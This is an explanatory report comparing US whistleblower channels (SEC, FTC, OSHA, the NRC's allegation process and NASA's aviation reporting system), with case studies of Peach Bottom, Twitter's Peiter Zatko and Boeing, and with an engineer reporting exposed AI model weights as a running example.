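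Security bodies keep their inquiries secret, so someone who gives them a tip usually hears little afterwards. That person also has no way to keep an inquiry open. Bloomberg Law's *US Ends Investigation Into Claims WhatsApp Chats Aren’t Private* (2026) reports that a US agency abruptly ended an investigation that year into claims that Meta can read encrypted WhatsApp messages, soon after a Commerce Department investigator had shared his conclusions "thus far" with other officials. The story relies on records and two unnamed people, and the end of an inquiry does not show that the claims were false. A federal judge separately dismissed a lawsuit making the same allegation because it gave too little detail about what its whistleblowers knew, which suggests that a tip is harder to set aside if it explains how the reporter knows something. The judge did not call the lawsuit frivolous, and he allowed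 the plaintiffs to refile, according to The Next Web's *Meta wins dismissal of WhatsApp privacy suit as judge questions whistleblower detail*.

### Reporting to a regulator

The SEC looks at whether a company misled investors or broke disclosure rules. Since 2023, those rules have required listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, and to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. The SEC could also act if a company falsely told investors that it tightly restricted access to its model weights, even though overly wide access is not itself an incident. The commission can demand documents, impose fines and order a company to stop breaking the rules, but it has no team dedicated to testing the security of model weights.

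Anyone can send the SEC a tip, and a person with a lawyer can do so anonymously. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. That year it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, or about $2,200 per tip received. A similar rough calculation for 2024, using the long-run average award, gave about $9,000. The share of award claims that the SEC granted also fell, from about 35% to 16%. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one explanation.

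The tipster usually learns nothing while the SEC investigates. If the investigation ends in penalties above $1 million, the SEC posts a public notice, which she has to watch for because she then has 90 days to claim an award.

Reporting to the SEC can also give her stronger protection than Sarbanes-Oxley does. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, she can go straight to a federal court and seek reinstatement, legal fees and double back pay, as Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, explains. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that this protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The engineer had emailed only her director when the company demoted her, so Dodd-Frank would not cover the demotion even if she sent the SEC a tip afterwards. If her case took three years, she could recover $240,000 in lost pay under Sarbanes-Oxley, plus interest. If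 she had also sent the SEC a good tip on 2 March, she could have recovered $480,000. Telling her employer first may still be the quickest way to close the accounts, but she can report to both on the same day.

The SEC also enforces Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting it about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Unlike most of Sarbanes-Oxley, the rule applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI employees relied on the rule in their 2024 complaint. They alleged that the company made staff give up such awards and get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues described the complaint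 as unresolved in June 2025. According to Debevoise, the SEC has since put less emphasis on enforcing the rule. The rule covers only contact with the SEC, so an agreement that stops an engineer from talking to a journalist or an outside assessor can comply with it.

The Justice Department has offered its own whistleblower awards since 2024. A company that learns of misconduct through an internal report can still qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it if it reports the misconduct to the department within 120 days, even if the employee has already done so. Debevoise warns that this gives both the company and the employee a reason to report first. The deadline covers only disclosure of the crime, so a company could meet it and still leave the contractors' accounts open.

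The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) seems a better fit for a weakness like the one Baig describes, because it polices companies that mislead consumers or protect their data badly. It can require a company to run a security programme and submit to outside checks for as long as 20 years. Baig believed WhatsApp was breaking such an order, which the FTC had imposed on Facebook (now Meta) along with a $5 billion penalty. Anyone can complain to the FTC, but it offers no award, and the law it enforces has no general ban on retaliation. This helps to explain why Baig's suit is about investors when most of his concerns were about users' data. The FTC is less suited to reports about model weights, because these are the company's own property, though it could act if the company had made false promises to customers about protecting the weights.

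### One case before all three

| | Labour: OSHA, under Sarbanes-Oxley | Security: FBI, CISA, export-control bureau | Regulatory: SEC and FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the employer punish a protected report? | Is there a threat to stop? | Did the company break a rule? |
| Accepts | Complaints from workers who suffered retaliation | Tips about crimes, weaknesses or illegal exports | Tips about misled investors (SEC) or harm to consumers (FTC) |
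| Deadline | 180 days after the retaliation | None for a tip | None for a tip; 90 days to claim an SEC award |
| Who investigates | An OSHA investigator, then a judge if either side objects | FBI or export agents; CISA staff mostly coordinate repairs | The agency's own lawyers and investigators |
| Protection for the reporter | Yes, if the report concerned a listed fraud or an SEC rule | Little, beyond the criminal law on reports of federal offences | Strong at the SEC, no general protection at the FTC |
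| Can order | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Export penalties; the FBI can search and arrest; CISA can only advise a private company | Fines and changes to how the company works |
| What the reporter hears | The employer's reply and a reasoned decision | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until the agency acts publicly |

Suppose the engineer complains to OSHA on 1 June and sends tips to the FBI and the SEC the same day. The FBI finds no sign that anyone took the weights and closes its file. OSHA has made no final decision by 28 November, so she goes to court, and two years later the company pays her $300,000 to settle. Nobody in the labour case has to establish whether contractors could copy the weights, because a reasonable belief is enough. The company can settle without closing any of the accounts.

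The company could also fix the weakness without the engineer being protected. An SEC lawyer might ask how the company restricts access to the weights, and the company might close the accounts that week so that it can give a good answer. The engineer would then have the fix she wanted when she wrote to her director, but she would still be demoted. She may also lose her retaliation case if the judge decides that her email never mentioned investors. The fix will not help her case, because being right about the weakness doesn't prove that the law protected her report.

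Some information passes between these bodies. For example, OSHA sends the SEC copies of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, so the SEC may learn about a security weakness from an employment dispute. But the SEC receives thousands of tips a year and has no duty to investigate each one, so an engineer's labour complaint may not get the weakness fixed.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker nicknamed "Mudge", became Twitter's top security executive in 2020 and lost his job in January 2022. Twitter said it dismissed him for poor performance and ineffective leadership. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million, largely for lost compensation. The agreement limited what he could say in public but still allowed him to file whistleblower complaints with the government and testify to Congress.

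In July 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent long disclosures about the company's security to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. Two months later he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Twitter could not protect its data because it did not know what it held or where. As a result, he said, employees had "too much access to too much data on too many systems". He also said that Twitter was more than a decade behind the industry's security standard when he arrived. Twitter called his account inaccurate.

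The payment therefore came before any of the three agencies had received his disclosures, and it did not resolve who could access users' data. Neither the SEC nor the FTC is known to have fined Twitter over what he disclosed. The $150 million penalty that the FTC had announced that May was for an older matter, Twitter's use of people's phone numbers and email addresses to target advertisements. Elon Musk cited the disclosures when he tried to back out of buying Twitter, but he bought it in October. Zatko was unusually senior and had evidence, lawyers and the attention of Congress, yet no agency has publicly ruled on whether he was right.

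Zatko's disclosures may have had more effect at another company. Baig says that WhatsApp's head of public policy remarked in a meeting that the weaknesses Baig had found might bring the company the same consequences as "Mudge to Twitter". If that is accurate, executives there took Zatko's case as a warning without waiting for a ruling, although by Baig's account they did not fix the weaknesses.

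## How nuclear workers report to their regulator

A worker at an American nuclear plant can report a security failure to a single regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to consider every report it receives. The NRC licenses the companies that operate reactors and many of those that make nuclear fuel or use radioactive materials. It calls a report an allegation, meaning an unverified claim that something is improper or inadequate. The term covers equipment faults, such as a broken alarm, as well as crimes.

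### From a phone call to a closing letter

Suppose a guard finds that contractors who left last year can still open a door near the control room with their old badges. He tells his supervisor, and a month later the badges still work. He can tell any NRC employee by phone, email or letter, or in person. The easiest one to find is probably a resident inspector, who works at the plant full time.

A guard who reports a security failure to the NRC needs no proof, because the agency sets no threshold for accepting an allegation. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the employee who takes the call records what the guard says and cannot accept anything off the record. If he refuses to give contact details, the employee notes the number on the caller ID and tells him so, which could alarm someone calling from the guardhouse. Because the report is about security, the employee also reminds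 him of the rules for passing on protected information, and arranges another way to give the details if the phone line is unsuitable.

The agency employee who receives a report should send it to an allegation coordinator within five days. The coordinator then convenes a review board, which typically includes managers, technical staff, a lawyer and an investigator. In an emergency the agency acts at once. Otherwise its staff generally don't check the claim or mention it to the plant's operator until the board has met. The rules in force in 2007 allowed up to 30 days for the board to meet.

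The board chooses how to check the claim. An inspector could try an old badge in the door. The operator could compare its list of working badges with its list of staff and send the NRC the result. If a manager deliberately left the badges working, the agency's Office of Investigations could open a case. At the end, the NRC sends the guard a letter with its conclusions, and he can write back if he thinks they are wrong.

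The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries throughout the process to keep a worker's name from their employer. It will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person made a report, and inspectors write up their findings without mentioning that an allegation prompted the inspection. But the agency warns workers that it may have to name them, for instance under a court order, in an emergency or to pursue an investigation of deliberate wrongdoing. A worker who is still too afraid to talk can ask for a written confidentiality agreement, though that also has exceptions.

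### When the employer retaliates

Suppose the guard's employer demotes him on 1 March. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a 1974 law, gives him 180 days, until 28 August, to complain in writing to the Department of Labor. The department can order the employer to reinstate him and pay his lost wages. He doesn't have to connect the badges to a fraud on investors, which an engineer at a listed AI company might have to do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

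A worker who faces retaliation can also complain to the NRC, which calls retaliation "discrimination". The NRC can take enforcement action against the employer, but the worker has to go to the Department of Labor to get his job back. Neither agency has to wait for the other, and a complaint to the NRC does not extend the 180-day deadline for filing with the Department of Labor.

When the Department of Labor tells the NRC about a section 211 complaint, NRC staff must get a copy and put the underlying concern through their own process, even if the worker complained only to the department. The SEC also receives copies of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, but it has no duty to investigate them. A nuclear worker's employment dispute is therefore more likely than a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to lead to an inspection of the underlying problem.

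Before the NRC investigates retaliation, it checks whether the worker has given facts suggesting four things: the worker made a protected report, action was taken against the worker, those responsible knew about the report, and the action was linked to the report. A Sarbanes-Oxley complainant has to prove much the same four things.

This test determines only whether a retaliation claim deserves a closer look. In 2024, 41% of the retaliation concerns from reactor workers passed it, up from 39% the year before, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*.

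A worker who passes the initial review can choose mediation with the employer before any investigation starts. A neutral third party runs the talks, and either side can leave. If they settle, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation, although its lawyers check the settlement for terms that would break its rules on protecting employees. The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and both sides accepted in eight cases. By April 2025, one case mediated in 2024 had settled and two were still open. In the past, about half of mediated cases have settled.

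The NRC argues that mediation repairs the damage to a workplace faster than an investigation does. That may be true for the two sides, but the guard's colleagues learn little from a private settlement about whether it is safe to report. The agency also ends up with no finding against a manager who might do the same again.

By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take up to a year. Of the complaints that passed the four-part test, 26% had closed. The worker had withdrawn in 83% of those closed cases, so about 4% of the complaints that passed had closed for other reasons.

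The withdrawals are harder to interpret than the open cases. A worker might withdraw because he has found a better job or no longer believes his claim. He might also withdraw out of fear, since the NRC must give his name to the employer before it can investigate retaliation against him.

### Reading a cluster of reports

Demoting one worker for raising a concern can stop a whole department from speaking up. The NRC typically sends a company a chilling effect letter when it concludes that several people at a site are reluctant to raise concerns and that the employer needs to act. The letter is meant to ensure that the employer is taking suitable steps to let staff speak freely, but it does not compensate anyone.

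The NRC also checks the number of reports from each site for signs of trouble. It counts anonymous reports and those from current and former employees and contractors, then compares the total with the median for operating reactor sites. Bigger sites get a higher threshold. The median was three in 2024. The 2025 median is two, calculated from the NRC's table *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*, which runs to January 2026.

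| Size of site | Closer review if reports exceed | Reports needed in 2024 | Reports needed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 × median | 7 | 5 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 × median | 10 | 7 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 × median | 14 | 10 |

This doesn't necessarily contradict Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits, because they counted internal reports, while the NRC counts reports made to the regulator. A nuclear worker who trusts his employer will usually report a fault there first, so a surge in reports to the regulator suggests that workers have lost that trust.

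Two sites crossed the threshold in 2024, and the NRC reached opposite conclusions about them. At Saint Lucie in Florida, reports from onsite sources rose from four in 2023 to 20. An inspection team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who said they felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the company's programme for raising them. A specialist then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department. The team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had deterred most operators from raising nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command, a problem the first 12 interviews had not revealed.

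Saint Lucie workers also made six retaliation complaints in 2024. The NRC substantiated none of them, and a third of the workers decided not to pursue theirs. The site does not appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which lists complaints that passed the four-part test. Managers can evidently frighten a department into silence without doing anything to an individual that would meet the test.

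The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, so Saint Lucie did not get one. The agency inspected the plant again instead, and in March 2025 its inspectors found no new problems. Reports about the plant fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which also counts reports from outside the site. Operators may trust their managers again, or they may have given up on reporting to the NRC.

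At Quad Cities in Illinois, onsite reports rose from three to 11, and more of the concerns involved security than any other department. Inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people, including security staff, and found that workers were comfortable raising concerns. They had already done a special inspection of the site's climate for raising concerns in August 2023, a year with only three reports, so the agency does not rely only on the number of reports to spot problems.

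Neither jump is likely to be due to chance. Saint Lucie had averaged 3.5 reports a year over the previous four years and Quad Cities fewer than two. But one bad manager or one argument over shifts can send several colleagues to the NRC in the same week, so reports are not independent. A large project can also push up the count. At Vogtle's two new reactors in Georgia, onsite sources made 38 reports in 2021, during construction, and four in 2024, when both were running.

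The threshold is also less reliable when the median is low. For 2025, it would pick out Columbia, Hatch, Palisades, River Bend and Wolf Creek. River Bend and Wolf Creek had only five reports each, and a site that averages two a year would get five or more by chance about one year in 19. Palisades, in Michigan, deserves more attention, with eight reports from all sources in 2025 and another six by June 2026. It returned to operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so restart work may explain some of the reports.

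A count of reports cannot identify a site where everyone keeps quiet, as the guards at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, did for months.

### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 a former security manager for Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the Peach Bottom plant for its operator, Exelon, sent a letter to the NRC's resident inspectors there. He wrote that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping for 10 minutes or more in their bullet-resistant towers and elsewhere. According to the letter, they woke up to answer radio checks, or colleagues woke them, and then they went back to sleep. He said that the guards feared retaliation and that Exelon knew about the sleeping. He suggested hidden cameras in the towers and in the area where guards waited between duties. He also asked the NRC not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut about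 the letter.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed how the agency handled this warning. A review board met on 29 March and 11 April and decided that the problem was not urgent, partly because the agency had failed to confirm similar claims in 2005. An engineer also thought the letter contradicted itself, because it said both that colleagues had seen guards asleep in the towers and that the sleeping guards were out of sight. A phone call to the former manager might have cleared this up, but the board respected his request not to be contacted. He told the inspector general that he had wondered whether the NRC would call anyway, and that he could have named guards who would back him up.

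On 30 April the NRC passed the warning to Exelon without his name. Its letter left out how the guards were avoiding detection, and it mentioned "other areas" but not his suggestion to watch the waiting area. That day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at the plant, but nobody had asked them to look for sleeping guards.

Exelon sent two investigators from its corporate staff. They interviewed five managers and nine guards and checked working hours, but never visited the waiting area. They confirmed none of the claims. The NRC inspector who reviewed Exelon's answer thought that random radio checks were the only practical way to catch a sleeping guard, but the letter had explained how guards got round them. The NRC closed the file on 22 August after one phone call to the plant about how the checks worked.

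Nineteen days later, a television reporter from WCBS in New York told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. He gave hardly any details at first, but the agency convened a review board that day and treated the matter as potentially serious. One of the guards had filmed colleagues on four occasions between March and August. The video showed 10 guards from one team, all in the waiting area. Exelon's investigators had interviewed nobody from that team, which was off duty when they visited.

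The video confirmed only part of the letter, because it did not show anyone asleep in a tower. NRC inspectors concluded that the sleeping had weakened some layers of the plant's security without significantly reducing its overall protection. Still, a guard asleep in a waiting area cannot respond quickly to an attack.

### Would a better inquiry have caught them?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had broken its own guidance. Staff were not supposed to refer allegations against an operator's management to that operator, yet two of the three concerns were about Exelon's managers. The guidance also told staff to consider whether the person objected to a referral, and the former manager had asked them to keep his letter from Exelon. The staff then accepted Exelon's answer with almost no checking.

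The NRC's own review, *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), was less critical. It concluded that staff had followed the process for two of the three concerns but should have looked harder at Exelon's answer to the claim that its managers knew about the sleeping. The reviewers were not sure a better inquiry would have changed the result. Guards from the security team in the video denied knowing about any sleeping even when NRC inspectors questioned them that autumn.

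That is a fair point about ordinary interviews, but the NRC could have reached two other sources, the former manager who had a list of names and the guard who was already filming in the spring. When Exelon questioned the guard in September, he refused to continue without the NRC present and contacted the agency himself. He might also have kept quiet in May, but the NRC had a better chance of getting him to talk than his employer did.

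The board made a different kind of mistake when it relied on earlier failures to confirm such claims. Suppose NRC staff thought it 50% likely that guards were sleeping, and an inquiry would catch sleeping guards one time in ten. After two inquiries found nothing, staff should still have thought it about 45% likely. Treating weak inquiries as strong evidence makes each new warning easier to dismiss. The engineer who reviewed the history admitted that he may have taken the 2007 letter less seriously because of it.

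### What the NRC changed

The first changes concerned guards. The NRC began random, unannounced visits to guard posts at every nuclear plant, including at night and on weekends, according to its letter to a senator (NRC, 2007). It also asked all reactor operators how they prevented guards from sleeping and covering for each other. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut and decided to employ its own guards.

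Changes to the reporting process took longer. The regional office that had handled the letter began asking operators to explain whom they had interviewed and why those people were enough. A panel of senior executives recommended further changes, which the NRC took into account in its *Management of Allegations* (2010). Either of two current rules could have helped at Peach Bottom. When someone writes asking for no contact, staff normally try once more to reach them, unless the review board decides against it. Staff explain the advantages of staying involved and ask whether the person would object to the NRC requesting information from the operator. Managers must also tell inspectors about open allegations in the areas they are going to inspect.

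The NRC still relies on operators to investigate allegations. In 2007 its rules instructed staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to them. In 2009 the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had passed the former manager's letter to the inspector general, urged the agency to change "many" to "few". POGO sees a conflict of interest in a company investigating its own management. The NRC now tells staff to request information from operators "whenever possible and appropriate", which is softer but still favors involving the operator.

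Asking the operator makes sense because it has the records and can fix a fault the same day, and because the NRC cannot inspect everything. The regional office responsible for Peach Bottom held about 350 review board meetings in 2007 alone. A referral works well for the guard's old badges, because the operator can produce a list and an inspector can check it by trying the door. It works badly when the answer depends on frightened employees telling their employer the truth. A referral also gives managers who already know about the problem time to hide the evidence, and if it is detailed enough, it can reveal who complained. Leaving out details protects that person, but at Peach Bottom it also meant that Exelon's investigators did not know where to look.

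### What the figures can show

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. The total includes suspicions raised by NRC employees as well as whistleblower reports. It also includes companies' reports of suspected wrongdoing by their own staff, which made up 48% of wrongdoing concerns. Onsite sources at operating reactors made 159 reports in 2024 and 134 in 2025, a fall of 16%. Both figures are sums from the agency's site-by-site table, because its list of annual reports, last updated in July 2025, ended with 2024 (NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports*).

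One allegation can contain several concerns, and the NRC judges each one separately. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. The rates for 2024 were lower, at 18% and 39%, but some materials concerns were still open. Materials concerns may be easier to check because many come from consumers who notice radioactive products, such as gunsights, on sale online, and an official can look at the advertisement.

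The 78% of reactor concerns that inquiries did not substantiate may include true ones. The warning about Peach Bottom was recorded as unsubstantiated, and it was at least partly true. If inquiries confirm only half of the true concerns and never confirm a false one, then 44% of concerns are true, twice the 22% that were substantiated. Nobody knows what share of true concerns inquiries miss, and it probably varies a lot by subject. An inspector can test whether an old badge still opens a door, but it is harder to confirm that a guard sleeps on duty, because the guard wakes up when someone knocks. The 22% also covers everything from retaliation to radiation protection, so it is not a success rate for security reports.

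A substantiated report rarely leads to formal action against the operator. Between January 2022 and June 2026, only three substantiated allegations, each at a different operating reactor site, led to a violation, an order or a similar step, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. The agency's tables of substantiated allegations for the same period add up to roughly 130 (NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* and an NRC update from June 2026), so about one in 43 led to formal action.

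This may be less alarming than it sounds, because many of the confirmed problems may have been minor, and an operator that fixes a fault promptly gives the regulator little reason to punish it. Seven of Saint Lucie's allegations from 2024 appear among the 130, and the NRC dealt with the site through repeated inspections. But the tables do not show whether the operator fixed each fault or how long that took, which would be the most useful information for the guard with the old badges.

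## How aviation workers report safety and security failures

American aviation workers have two reporting channels, while nuclear workers have one. A pilot who wants to report her own mistake can write to NASA, which has no power to punish her. A mechanic who wants to accuse his airline of breaking safety rules can go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers and can fine them. Other industries have copied the NASA channel, but it does little for workers who want to report their employer.

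### Confessing to a space agency

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, but no system existed for warning other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

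The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that did not enforce the law, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The FAA helps fund it and has a rule against using the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern crimes or accidents.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. She reports it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on an online form, with her name and phone number in a strip at the top. Two analysts screen her report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look for urgent hazards, group reports about the same event, and may phone her with questions. They then remove everything that could identify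 her or her airline, send the strip back to her as a receipt, and destroy the original, so NASA keeps no record of who she was. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It also puts selected reports, without names, in a searchable public database. The pilot never learns what came of her report, because NASA no longer knows who filed it. She may read about similar cases in NASA's monthly newsletter.

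NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it warned Los Angeles airport about confusing markings on a patch of pavement. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge the painted "X" there and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA promised to correct a navigation chart. Neither had reason to resist, since the fixes were cheap and nobody was in trouble.

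### The four conditions for escaping a penalty

Confidentiality does not help a pilot whose mistake the FAA has already seen on radar. The FAA therefore also waives the penalty for people who report to NASA, if they meet four conditions set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- They broke the rule by accident, not deliberately.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of the competence or qualifications the job requires.
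- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the five years before.
- They can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The FAA can still record that she broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. The waiver does not bind her employer.

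The waiver gives her a selfish reason to report. Suppose a suspension would cost her 30 days' pay at $600 a day, or $18,000, and the FAA has a 5% chance of learning of her mistake from radar or a controller. The waiver is then worth $900 to her. The form takes about half an hour, and the FAA cannot use it to find her. But for the engineer with $1.2 million in unvested shares, reporting creates a risk that she would not otherwise face.

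This incentive is weaker for mistakes that nobody else can detect. Radar can show that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, but a mechanic who refits a part wrongly may be the only person who knows. Mechanics sent 260 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, or 3%, while pilots sent 69%. The gap may have other causes, such as differences in how airlines collect reports from each group.

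People lose this protection when their reports describe an accident or mention a crime. NASA sends accident reports, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It sends reports that mention a crime, also with names, to the Justice Department and the FAA, so a baggage handler who writes that a colleague sells security badges could become a named witness in a criminal case. NASA's form warns people not to report crimes on it, so she would need another channel for one of the most serious security failures she could notice.

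### What two million reports can show

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and it has kept growing since. Few reports lead to an alert:

| Period | Reports | Alerts | Alerts as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to December 2023 | 2,068,784 | 7,436 | 0.36% |
| April 1976 to April 2026 | Over 2.3 million | Over 8,150 | About 0.35% |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 0.41% |

The later figures come from a newsletter marking the system's fiftieth anniversary (NASA (2026)). Many reports describe mistakes that need no urgent action, and several people may report the same event, so the figures do not mean that NASA ignores more than 99% of reports. But someone who wants a particular fault fixed cannot count on NASA to pursue it.

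Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimates that it would receive up to about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them. Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the company, the union and the FAA review reports together and prefer retraining to punishment. In most cases, then, the employer sees the report before NASA does. NASA's independence matters most to the people who send it the other 18,900 or so reports directly. The system costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report at that volume.

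The number of reports cannot show how often mistakes happen, because it also depends on how easy it is to report and how many flights there are. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. Over that time, electronic forms and forwarding by airlines made reporting easier. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet and there were fewer flights to report on.

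Comparing the number of reports across types of mistake is also unreliable, because crews may report a much larger share of their altitude errors than mechanics do of their skipped checks. Trends over a few months are ambiguous too. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting programme for small operators, fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that seasonal effects and better compliance could explain the fall, but that people may also have been reporting less. According to Hooey, Charles Billings, the NASA researcher who helped to design ASRS, thought the value lay in studying what people wrote rather than in counting reports.

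NASA says the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is unknowable. Airline crashes have become much rarer since 1976, but over the same years airlines also got better engines, better simulators and equipment that warns of collisions. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, so there are no American airlines without it to compare against. NASA credits the system with contributing to several reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, though this is the programme's own view of its influence. The alerts are firmer evidence, but they show only that somebody removed a hazard, not that the hazard would have killed anyone.

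There is even less evidence on security. NASA's breakdown of 1,556 alerts from 2014 to 2023 has no category for cybersecurity, while a quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airport facilities. The reports closest to cybersecurity are usually crews' accounts of jammed or misleading GPS signals. In August 2018 an airliner descending through smoke in Idaho strayed towards a mountain during apparent GPS interference from military tests, and a controller noticed in time. The magazine IEEE Spectrum found the controller's account in NASA's database in 2021. Crews and controllers can report interference because they see its effects, but a flaw in the navigation software would be visible mainly to engineers at the company that wrote it, and most reports come from other people.

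### Accusing an employer

Hooey, who directed ASRS, described it in 2021 as neither a whistleblowing system nor an enforcement system. Workers who want to accuse an airline can instead seek protection under the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21), passed in 2000. It bars airlines and their contractors from punishing workers who report breaches of air safety rules to their employer or the government. Congress extended the law to aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

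Suppose a supervisor tells a mechanic to sign for an inspection that nobody did. He refuses, reports it, and loses his job on 1 March. He has 90 days, until 30 May, to complain to the Department of Labor, half the time that Sarbanes-Oxley allows. The department handles the retaliation complaint and notifies the FAA, whose whistleblower programme investigates the missing inspection. The FAA can fine the airline and require it to correct the problem. The mechanic can also report the missing inspection directly to the FAA, even if the airline has not punished him.

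| | NASA's reporting system | AIR21 and the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical report | "I made a mistake" | "My employer is breaking the rules" |
| Names | NASA removes the reporter's and the company's | The FAA needs the company's, and the employer learns who filed a retaliation complaint |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 90 days after retaliation; none for a report to the FAA |
| What the reporter can gain | No fine or suspension from the FAA | Reinstatement and back pay |
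| What happens to the employer | It may receive an alert | It may face an investigation and a fine |

The mechanic is worse off if he obeyed the supervisor and signed. NASA's waiver would not cover a deliberate false signature. He could still claim AIR21's protection against his employer, because the law excludes workers who deliberately break a rule on their own initiative, not those following an order. But the FAA could still suspend his licence for the false signature. People who took part in the wrongdoing therefore risk the most by reporting it, although they often have the best evidence.

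AIR21 cases can also take years, and the law lacks the Sarbanes-Oxley rule that lets a worker move a delayed case to federal court. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017. No judge had decided his case when he died by suicide in March 2024.

### Boeing's reporting channels

Boeing had several internal channels for reporting safety concerns when a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. A group of experts was already studying those channels because Congress had ordered a review after the earlier 737 MAX crashes. The group held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and published its findings that February in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

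Boeing employees did not understand which channel to use, and they doubted that Speak Up, the company's main reporting tool, would keep them anonymous. Most preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not establish whether anyone systematically recorded and resolved those reports. OpenAI's policy has the same weakness. Boeing also did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports.

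The most serious finding was that a manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also have to investigate safety reports from the manager's own part of the company. Some employees hesitated to report because they feared that manager would retaliate. The panel also noted that Boeing told staff to "Seek, Speak, & Listen" but gave little or no attention to seeking or listening.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, inspect parts or do other work on the FAA's behalf while drawing a Boeing salary. Boeing had reorganised their management to make them more independent, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible through pay and furlough decisions. Some of these employees said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

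Two disputes at Boeing are consistent with this pattern, though the evidence for them is weaker. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate hearing in April 2024 that when he raised concerns, his employer ignored him and told him "to shut up". The next day, a union for Boeing engineers took legal action over two members. It alleged that both had received identical negative reviews in 2022 after arguing with supervisors about safety for six months. The two members said they had avoided Speak Up because they feared the company would ignore them. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing called the union's allegations unsubstantiated.

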